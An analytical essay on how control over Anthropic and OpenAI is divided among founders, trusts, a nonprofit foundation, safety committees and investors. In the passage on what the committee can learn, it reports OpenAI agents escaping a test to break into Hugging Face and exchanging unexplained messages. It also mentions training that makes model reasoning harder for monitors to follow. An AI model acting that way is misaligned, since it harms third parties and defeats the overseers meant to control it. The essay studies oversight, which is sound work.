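The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos noticed that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not on the list. According to the prospectus, people often call him a co-founder, but he has no part in the 50.1%. Counting the co-founders named in news stories would therefore give the wrong number of members.

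Each member has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and any four of the seven can direct it. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, a founder's vote is decisive when exactly three of the other six agree with it, which happens in 20 of 64 combinations. All seven are decisive equally often, so within Founder LLC each has an index of one-seventh, and the chief executive has no more power than Olah. If the two Amodeis always voted together, they would need only two of the other five, and their joint index would be one-third, slightly more than their combined two-sevenths when voting separately.

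The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carried Reuters' account of a draft filing in September, contrasted this arrangement with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. The contrast is real for votes, but the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, so outsiders have no past split by which to judge how independently they vote.

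Some decisions inside Founder LLC require more than a bare majority, which makes them easier to block. If a decision needed five votes, for instance, three founders could stop it, whereas under majority rule it would take four.

Without a majority among the founders, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A vote, subject to a quorum. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour of a merger, the Class F share also splits 60 to 40, and the merger passes with 60% of the total. The public investors, who have an index of zero when the founders agree, decide the matter when the founders are deadlocked. With seven members, a deadlock requires somebody to abstain or stay away. With six, three founders who oppose their colleagues can deadlock Founder LLC and leave the decision to the other stockholders, which may be useful if they expect those stockholders to agree with them.

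| Founders remaining | Votes for a majority | Tie possible if all vote | How often one founder's vote is decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | No | 20 of 64 combinations (31%) |
| 6 | 4 | Yes | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| 5 | 3 | No | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 3 | 2 | No | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Each departure tends to leave control with fewer people, until too few founders remain for the arrangement to continue. Libnanews reports that once fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two periods total about eighteen months. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which discussed October's preliminary version, put the delay at about three years. Anthropic may have shortened it in November, or one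 of the two reports may have misread a complicated clause. Either way, one or two people could direct the Class F share for a year or more. The dissolution of Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders decide general matters, and the trust keeps its seats if the Class T share still exists. The board would divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year, KSL reported. On a board of seven, the largest group would have three members, so if the Class T share were also gone, someone who bought every vote in the company would still need two annual elections to replace a majority of the directors.

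### How much of the company the founders own

Anthropic's seven founders hold equal stakes, each a small part of the company, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives this as part of the reason for the special share. Each founder had about 240 million Class A shares before the offering and sold 3,378,378 of them, or about 1.4%. The sale and the company's issue of new shares reduced each founder's holding from about 3.6% of Class A to 3.2%.

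The 3.2% is a share of Class A, not of the whole company, because the Class N partners own part of the company too. Together the seven founders had about 1.67 billion shares after the offering, worth about $139 billion at the offer price. KSL reported in October that people expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, they owned about 9% of the company, compared with 22% of Class A. These counts include some options and stock units, which carry no votes until they turn into shares, but those make up only about 1% of each holding.

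The founders hold about a tenth of the company's value but cast just over half of its general votes, or three-fifths counting their personal shares. The gap may widen, because they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. If they gave that 80% away, they would own less than 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general votes. This is because the special votes do not depend on an economic stake, according to the prospectus as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

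Founders with little money at risk have less reason to rush out a model to lift the share price, but they also lose less if they run the company badly. Anthropic calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but warns in its prospectus that their interests may differ from other stockholders' and that the structure could obstruct a takeover or an attempt to remove directors. The Los Angeles Times column concluded that ordinary shareholders would have to take the founders' devotion to humanity on faith. People who own no shares but whom the company's models might harm must do the same, although they have the trustees.

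### Who chooses the trustees, and what they can do

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it planned for the trust to eventually elect three of the company's five directors. At the end of that year, the trust elected one of the five. Since then the board has grown to seven and the trust's share to four.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, so neither stockholders nor founders can vote them out. But if the trustees begin to choose agreeable people, nobody outside the group can correct the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The membership has changed a good deal. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was a trustee in 2023.

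Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds stock units for 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Before the listing, a charitable fund he set up expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million more. That money is for charity, and Hastings is already very rich, so it probably doesn't sway him much. Still, a director the trust elects may be less disinterested than a trustee.

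The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee, even after it had gained its full share of the board. The trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not set strategy, according to Libnanews.

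The trustees can ask the directors they elected to dismiss the chief executive, and replace any who refuse. If all four of the seats they elect are filled, those directors can then outvote the other three. But directors owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees, and must balance the interests listed in the law on public benefit corporations, so a director who thought the dismissal was a mistake would be right to vote against it. TheWrap's article made the milder point that directors do not easily forget who nominated them and why.

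In the structure that loops described in October, the chief executive could break a tie on the board. One of the trust's seats was vacant, leaving three directors from the trust and three others, and on a split along those lines Dario Amodei's side would have won. A casting vote on a board of six is equivalent to holding two of seven votes. It gives the chief executive a Banzhaf index of one-third and each of the others two-fifteenths, whereas on a full board all seven have one-seventh. If he used the casting vote to save his own job, somebody would probably sue over the conflict of interest. The trust can avoid the problem by filling its seat, so a long vacancy is worth watching.

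### Who can change or end the trust

The trust's power rests on the charter, which gives the Class T share its rights, and on the trust agreement, which sets out how the trustees hold that share. The charter rights are well protected. The certificate that loops read before the listing had no clause that let stockholders override the trust. The company could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed.

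From this, loops inferred that any way round the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Lawyers who helped design the trust had said much the same in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They wrote that a supermajority of stockholders, well above half, could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" that protected stockholders from the trustees, and said the required fraction would rise as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. A power like this, which lets a large majority of stockholders end the trustees' role, is a termination right.

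Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on his site AI Lab Watch, suggested in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the trust might be empty in practice, because stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. He pointed out that Anthropic had not published the terms, including how large a majority stockholders needed. If the threshold was 60% and a few investors held most of the stock, they could have ended the trust easily, whereas a 95% threshold would have required nearly every stockholder to agree. He added that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

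Critics also worried about a clause that lets the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders enforce the trust. The clause is probably less alarming than it sounds, because a trust that exists for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue, so somebody else needs the right to take the trustees to court if they break its terms.

The prospectus answers part of the charge by confirming that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Public investors also cannot form a large majority against the founders, because Class A shares never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would probably do so through Class E shares, which give them votes on limited matters but no money. There would be little point in creating such a class unless Anthropic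 wanted staff to have a say on a few large questions.

If that reading is right, the termination right, which in the 2023 design belonged to stockholders in general, including investors who wanted a return, now seems to belong largely to people who work at Anthropic because of the listing. This makes the trust safer from impatient fund managers but perhaps more vulnerable to the executives its directors supervise. Employees could act as a check, because many joined out of concern about AI and the founders cannot simply order them to vote a certain way. But employees also report to the founders and own stock, and at OpenAI in November 2023, most of the staff sided with the dismissed chief executive against the board.

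The strength of this check depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need. If they need only a bare majority, an unpopular delay to a model might turn enough of the staff against the trustees. If they need a much larger majority, a few hundred worried researchers could protect the trust.

Stein-Perlman's last complaint still stands. The trust has put well-known people on the board, which proves that it uses its power, but nothing public suggests that the founders or investors objected to any of them. Robert Dahl's test of power requires a disagreement, so these appointments don't show who would win one.

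### If the trustees and the founders fell out

The Los Angeles Times called it murky what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and used the board majority against them. The rules allow at least a guess at what each side could do.

The trustees could probably act first, because they need only agree among themselves, while the founders would have to organise a staff vote. A new board majority could dismiss the chief executive within days. It might also threaten the Class F share. If founders must remain at the company to count as eligible, as the Los Angeles Times' description suggests, dismissing five of them would start the countdown to the end of the founders' control. The charter may well protect founders whom the board pushes out, and dismissing five at once would probably destroy the company. Even so, the Class F share gives the founders less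 security than the 50.1% figure alone suggests.

The founders would have about eighteen months on that timetable, which is ample time to overrule the trust if the employees back them. They could also threaten to leave and start again elsewhere, as they did in 2020. Knowing this, the trustees might never begin. They might settle for asking the chief executive to delay a model, and he might agree in order to avoid a fight. Outsiders would then see the delay without knowing that the trust had asked for it. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's at Anthropic, although the company had tried hard to make itself stable.

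### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Elsewhere the count is simpler, because no trust or other outside body elects directors.

| Company | Votes per share | Smallest group that can carry a general vote | Board seats that group can fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Class A one, Class B ten | Mark Zuckerberg | All |
| Alphabet | Class A one, Class B ten, Class C none | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | All |
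| SpaceX | Class A one, Class B ten | Elon Musk, who had 85.1% before the listing | All |
| Anthropic | Class A one, Class F 50.1% of the total | Any four of seven founders | Three of seven |

Zuckerberg and Musk each have a Banzhaf index of 1 on a simple-majority vote. For Alphabet, suppose for simplicity that Page had 27% of the votes, Brin 25% and outside stockholders 48%. If all the outside stockholders voted the same way, any two of the three blocs would win, so each would have an index of one-third, even though the outsiders' bloc was nearly twice the size of Brin's. In practice outside stockholders disagree, which helps the founders. But if Page and Brin disagreed on something important, the outside stockholders would decide it.

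*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, whose structure resembles the Class T half of Anthropic's design. A family trust holds most of a class of Times shares that elects about 70% of the directors, and public investors elect the rest. But the trustees belong to the family or act for it, and the family owns a good deal of stock, so they have money at stake as well as a mission to protect.

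### Shares, votes and releases

Votes at Anthropic are not proportional to financial stakes. A partner with billions of dollars of Class N stock has fewer votes on a general matter than someone who bought one Class A share for $83. Dario Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds through irrevocable proxies, even though he will never get the money back.

Anthropic decides on model releases under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Trustees and stockholders can affect those decisions only by changing who sits on the board, or by creating concern that they will. Treating the right to elect directors as control over releases is therefore the more serious mistake.

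The founders have more direct ways to influence a release, mostly through their jobs. The Amodeis run the company, and Brown is chief compute officer, a job closely tied to deciding which projects get chips. Kaplan is chief science officer, McCandlish is chief architect, Olah leads research on the models' inner workings, and Clark runs the company's institute. They would hold these jobs without the Class F share, and it would not stop a majority of the board from removing them.

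## Testing a nonprofit parent's control: the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trustees have over Anthropic. It appoints every director, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven, and one of the foundation's committees can stop a release without asking the company's board. But a parent can hold a veto for years without being able to use it. Whether it can use such rights depends partly on who sits on its board, how those people learn what the company is doing, whether they have their own staff, and which decisions the rights cover.

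### How the nonprofit kept control

When OpenAI added its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary but did little else. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

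In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit parent's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the two officials pressed it to, and the nonprofit stayed in charge. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it had always met its legal obligations and would continue to.

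The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to it, though neither endorsed it outright. In return, they received nearly identical commitments. California's are in a six-page contract with the nonprofit, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection.

| Subject | Main commitment |
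| --- | --- |
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| Duty | On safety and security, the directors consider only the mission |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Consent | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or weaken the Foundation's special stock |
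| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board |
| Reporting | The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |

Before 2025, the nonprofit managed the whole business. Under these terms, it has a say only over a few corporate changes, who the directors are, and safety and security, and the company's board decides the rest.

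### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N common stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock. The Foundation keeps this power as long as it holds that stock, whatever fraction of the company it owns.

The memorandum deliberately gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only the "power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, points out that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaigners feared that investors would use this vote against directors they thought took the mission too seriously.

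Investors would find that difficult. Suppose every share counts in the vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal. The other stockholders hold 74% and need 66.7%, so nine-tenths of their votes would have to favor removal, and any holder of 8% who sided with the Foundation could block it. If they succeeded, they could remove three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose all three replacements.

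Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. The nonprofit's board could once do it by simple majority, but bylaws adopted during the restructuring require a vote of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The analysis comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Sam Altman is the only employee on the nine-member board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him, and any three could block his removal.

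But the Foundation may be able to get around the rule. Its own board has eleven members. If the two who do not sit on the company's board wanted to dismiss Altman, and four of those who sit on both boards agreed, they would have only four of the six votes they need on the company's board. But they would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If a simple majority is enough there, they could remove two of Altman's supporters from the company's board, appoint two people who agree with them, and hold the vote again. No published rule seems to prevent this, although Altman also has a vote at the Foundation and everybody would know about the plan in advance.

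### Two boards with nine people in common

The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but all nine of them also sit on its board, so they would largely be deciding whether to remove themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control means nothing, and its main effect is to protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk. Rights designed to keep out a hostile buyer can also protect the mission, but the case that they do is weaker because the Foundation has never replaced a director for being too relaxed about safety.

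OpenAI could reply that most supervisors depend on the people they supervise for information, and that the overlap solves this problem because directors who sit on both boards routinely read the company's papers. The legal conflict is also limited to ordinary business, such as the price of a subscription, where a director of the company weighs stockholders' interests and a director of the charity does not. The attorneys general made the duty the same on both boards for safety and security, so a director who votes to delay a dangerous model cannot be breaching a duty to stockholders.

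A conflict of habit and interest remains. The same nine people spend much of their time on revenue, fundraising and a stock listing, and must set all of that aside when somebody raises a safety problem. The memorandum requires yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers. When the deal was announced, CalMatters asked OpenAI what other safeguards would keep the Foundation independent and got no answer (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

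### The directors who sit only at the Foundation

For most of the first year, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second by late October 2026, but their wording differed slightly. Delaware's called for at least two such directors, including Kolter. California's called for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides him. If "current" meant someone already on the Foundation's board in 2025, an existing director would have had to give up a seat on the company's board. If it meant anyone in office at the deadline, a new appointee would qualify.

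In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed a newcomer, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the minimum but calls its timing, about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over safety, a public relations move. That may be so, but the choice of person matters more than the motive. Christiano has spent his career on the possibility that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and a company that wanted a quiet second director could have chosen someone else.

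When the Foundation's board had ten members, Kolter needed the votes of five directors who also sit on the company's board to form a majority. Christiano's arrival brings the board to eleven, and he and Kolter together need four. They still cannot outvote the other directors, but a safety dispute now begins with two people on the same side, who are harder to ignore than a lone dissenter.

According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. He holds that title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, so the recusals almost certainly apply to his work there. If they applied to the Safety and Security Committee, he would have joined a committee on model safety and promised not to discuss OpenAI or its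 models. As a result of the recusals, the government loses his help with the evaluations he knows best.

### What else the directors have at stake

In July 2026, two bankers joined both boards: David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw the appointments as the clearest sign yet that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the bankers' experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses.

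In an assessment published that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the ten directors who were on the board before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. All six vote on the company's board, where Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman are the only voting directors without such ties.

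These ties create different incentives. The owner of a data centre benefits if OpenAI grows as fast as possible. A bank wants good models early, but it could also lose a great deal from a model that can break into computer systems. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide whether an outside interest disqualifies someone. The directors therefore judge one another, and OpenAI has not published the standard they use.

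The Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's share price. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A delay that took 1% off the share price would cost it $1.4 billion on the equity alone, more than the $1 billion it promised in March 2026 to give away over the following year. It also has a warrant, which OpenAI says will bring it significant additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The campaigners think the warrant could lead the safety committee to favour speed. The fifteen-year term weakens their point somewhat, since one disaster in that time might make the warrant worthless. But the Foundation's whole endowment is stock in the company it supervises,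 so it is not a disinterested supervisor, even if every dollar goes to good causes.

### The Safety and Security Committee since 2024

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members were four directors, including Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical and policy staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

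| Date | Directors on the committee | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman; Nakasone from June | Recommends measures to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Oversees launches along with the full board and can delay them |
| October 2025 | Kolter remains chair | As a committee of the Foundation, can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds |
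| September 2026 | Christiano joins | No announced change |

Altman and the staff members left the committee in September 2024, when it finished a 90-day review of the company's safeguards and became what OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) calls an independent oversight committee. Their departure fixed an obvious fault, since Altman had been helping to oversee his own launches, but it also removed the people who knew most about the models. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and can read a technical evaluation himself, but for two years the other members were an internet executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second technical specialist.

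If all the members named in 2024 are still on the committee, three of its five current members also sit on the company's board. The agreements bar only the committee's chair from that board, so company directors could make up most of the committee indefinitely.

The memorandum confirms that the committee may halt a release. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right could matter when time is short, because the company would have to wait for the committee's approval, whereas with only a power to halt, the committee would let a release go ahead by saying nothing. The memorandum adds that the approval right should be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but OpenAI has not published that practice. It could be a formal vote before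 every major launch, or a briefing after which executives proceed if nobody on the committee objects.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. So the committee has real power in at least some cases, but because OpenAI complied without objecting, these cases don't show who would prevail in a dispute.

### What the committee can learn, and with whose help

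The committee is a good place to look for the mechanism Robert Michels described. Its members have other jobs, and the company they oversee has thousands of employees. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports and talks to the safety and security teams.

The attorneys general secured better access for the chair, Kolter. Besides observing board meetings, he may attend board committee meetings, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety and security material the board gets. Christiano is also an observer on the company's board. But Kolter's right to materials covers only papers already written for the board, so it will not get him a worrying test result that a manager decides not to pass up.

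Management may not know about safety failures either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had noticed in May that the agents were exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant, and the company took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

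A committee with its own staff could ask questions between meetings and read the raw results. The Foundation apparently has no such staff. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), its hires in March 2026 included heads of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, a finance chief and a director of operations, and it was still looking for an executive director. The AI resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, addresses model safety, but by giving grants. Asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can halt a release, although he was answering a question about research and may not have meant to describe the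 Foundation's whole role.

The shortage of oversight staff is hard to blame on the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and tools that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So either the board has not asked for oversight staff, or it has them and has not told anyone, or the company is in breach. The first seems most likely, because nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be making the request to themselves. Borrowed employees would be an imperfect solution anyway, because they would expect to return to working for the people they had been checking. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own specialists, and one per cent of its promised $1 billion would pay for a small team.

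Outside assessors may help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. For the Foundation's purposes, it would be useful to know whether the assessors can go directly to Kolter when they disagree with management, and whether he can ask them to look into something.

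### What counts as "safety and security"

Everything distinctive about the Foundation's control depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. On these issues, directors must ignore stockholders' interests and the committee has its approval right, while on all others the company's directors balance stockholders' interests against other interests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly which issues count. The memorandum says they include all decisions that the committee's members make in that role, which is circular unless one knows what the role is. To define the role, the memorandum refers to a written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on 15 September 2024, and quotes one passage from it, about overseeing safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment". OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract that contains the approval right.

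Releasing a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is clearly a safety decision, even without a definition of the term. But engineers might find a training method that makes a model much cheaper to run and also makes its reasoning harder for monitoring software to follow. A research manager could reasonably call that an efficiency improvement, and the committee might not hear of it until the company had spent months training the model. Military sales are also an uncertain case, and the campaigners asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. They regretted that the mission-only duty did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

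In practice, whoever prepares the agenda probably sorts decisions into the two categories. That person could cause a non-decision by leaving an item off. A researcher could test for this by requesting a year of the committee's agendas and comparing them with the decisions that later turned out to be dangerous.

Even inside the boundary, a director who considers only the mission could favour an early release. They might honestly believe it serves humanity, because people benefit from the model sooner or because the income keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The clause forbids directors to favour a release for the sake of stockholders' returns, but it can't stop them from concluding that what is good for OpenAI's finances is also good for humanity. Most people who run a company with a mission probably already believe the same about their own company.

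A scholar of nonprofits, writing in The Conversation, noticed that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax form for 2024. The attorneys general tied the directors' duty to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the new wording on the tax form should not change that duty, although it may reflect a change in attitude at OpenAI.

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish, is more specific. OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Delaware's lawyers regarded the Charter as an important concession. Not For Private Gain noted, however, that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has also not explained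 who would decide whether a rival qualified, a difficult decision for the company to make itself because the most likely candidates are its competitors.

### The critics' tally and the annual report

By September 2026, lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, had reviewed each term of the agreements for Not For Private Gain. They rated OpenAI compliant on five of the twenty terms and presumed it compliant on eight. They rated it potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only duty, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. They left the other four open or partly met. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those four, at least if the term is read to allow a newcomer.

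They oppose the restructuring, and some of their evidence is thin. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which shows that something went badly wrong, but not that a director considered stockholders when he should have considered the mission. Incompetence would explain it just as well. They are more restrained elsewhere, which makes their tally more useful. Outsiders can check four of the five terms they could confirm, such as where the headquarters is and whether the Charter is still on the website. They could confirm the fifth, the power to halt releases, only because Kolter had to testify. For the eight terms they presumed, they mostly had no sign of a breach and little means of finding one.

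When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said that the attorneys general had helped to strengthen its governance, that the committee oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI, and that the Foundation is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. These claims are compatible with the critics' facts, but the two sides disagree about whether part-time directors with no known staff can do what the announcement describes.

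The annual report should help settle this. Delaware does not require public benefit corporations to report to the public, but the agreements require OpenAI to do so, and its first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when the campaigners wrote in September. It is unconfirmed whether it has done so since, so its account of its own progress cannot yet be used as evidence either way.

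The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, which a company could do by writing only about medical research and schools. The campaigners asked for the committee's contract, the dates of and reasons for any delays it required, its staffing and budget, what it heard about safety incidents and when, and how directors handle their two roles. A single dated example would be more useful than a long description of the process. If the report showed that the committee saw a model six weeks before launch, asked for another test and got it, outsiders could begin to judge whether the committee sees models early enough to influence their release.

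### What a stock listing would do to the Foundation's rights

OpenAI is considering a public offering as early as 2027. Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage but not its power to appoint directors, which belongs to the Class N stock. The campaigners estimated that fundraising in March 2026 might already have cut its stake from 26% to about 22%. At that level, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 86% of the other stockholders' votes, compared with 90% before. If the stake fell to 15%, it would take 78%. But a listing would also spread the shares among many more owners, and it would be difficult to get that large a share of them to agree.

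The agreements give the Foundation's control some protection against a redesign. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates new stock that votes on the election of directors, issues more Class N stock, or changes its certificate in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. An exception covers issuing Class B common stock in an acquisition and authorising more Class B stock. Because the exception appears in a clause about votes on directors, anyone reading a future prospectus should check what votes Class B carries.

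The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The committee's approval right has weaker protection because it rests on a contract that the company and the Foundation can amend. They need only send the attorney general any material changes promptly, except that the Foundation must give advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority.

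So outside investors cannot take these rights without the consent of the Foundation's board. The memorandum leaves the board free to give up the Class N stock, and bankers might tell it that the company would fetch a higher price with ordinary voting rules. Nine of the eleven board members weighing that advice would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

A stock market listing could also improve matters. On Nasdaq, OpenAI could claim the controlled-company exemption that Anthropic uses, but the memorandum would still require independent directors to fill its audit, pay and nominations committees. OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus too. Anthropic's prospectus revealed much about its trust that outsiders had spent three years guessing at, and investors in OpenAI will want to know precisely when a charity's committee can stop the company from selling its main product.

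## What investors and suppliers can force

Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI but cannot appoint any of its directors, and the technology companies that own part of Anthropic mostly hold non-voting stock. These investors may still affect when a model is released, because OpenAI and Anthropic need far more chips and money than they have.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained this kind of influence with a theory called resource dependence. Every organisation needs things that outsiders control, such as money, materials and customers. In their theory, an outsider's influence grows with how much the organisation needs the resource, how few others could supply it, and how freely the outsider can withhold it. An organisation may need something that makes up little of its budget, as an office needs electricity.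 A supplier that must deliver under a long contract may have little influence even if it sells something vital.

Dependence can also be mutual, and a supplier is in a poor position to threaten its largest customer. Pfeffer and Salancik added that outsiders get their way more often when they can see whether the organisation has complied, and when nobody else important is demanding the opposite. An investor can easily see whether a company has met a launch date, but a safety committee or a government may be asking for a later one.

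### Microsoft's loosening hold on OpenAI

In 2019, Microsoft had strong leverage over OpenAI by all of these tests. It invested $1 billion in what was still a small laboratory, and its Azure service became the only cloud computing service OpenAI could use, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft also became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses. But OpenAI later needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide, so it turned to other companies, including Oracle.

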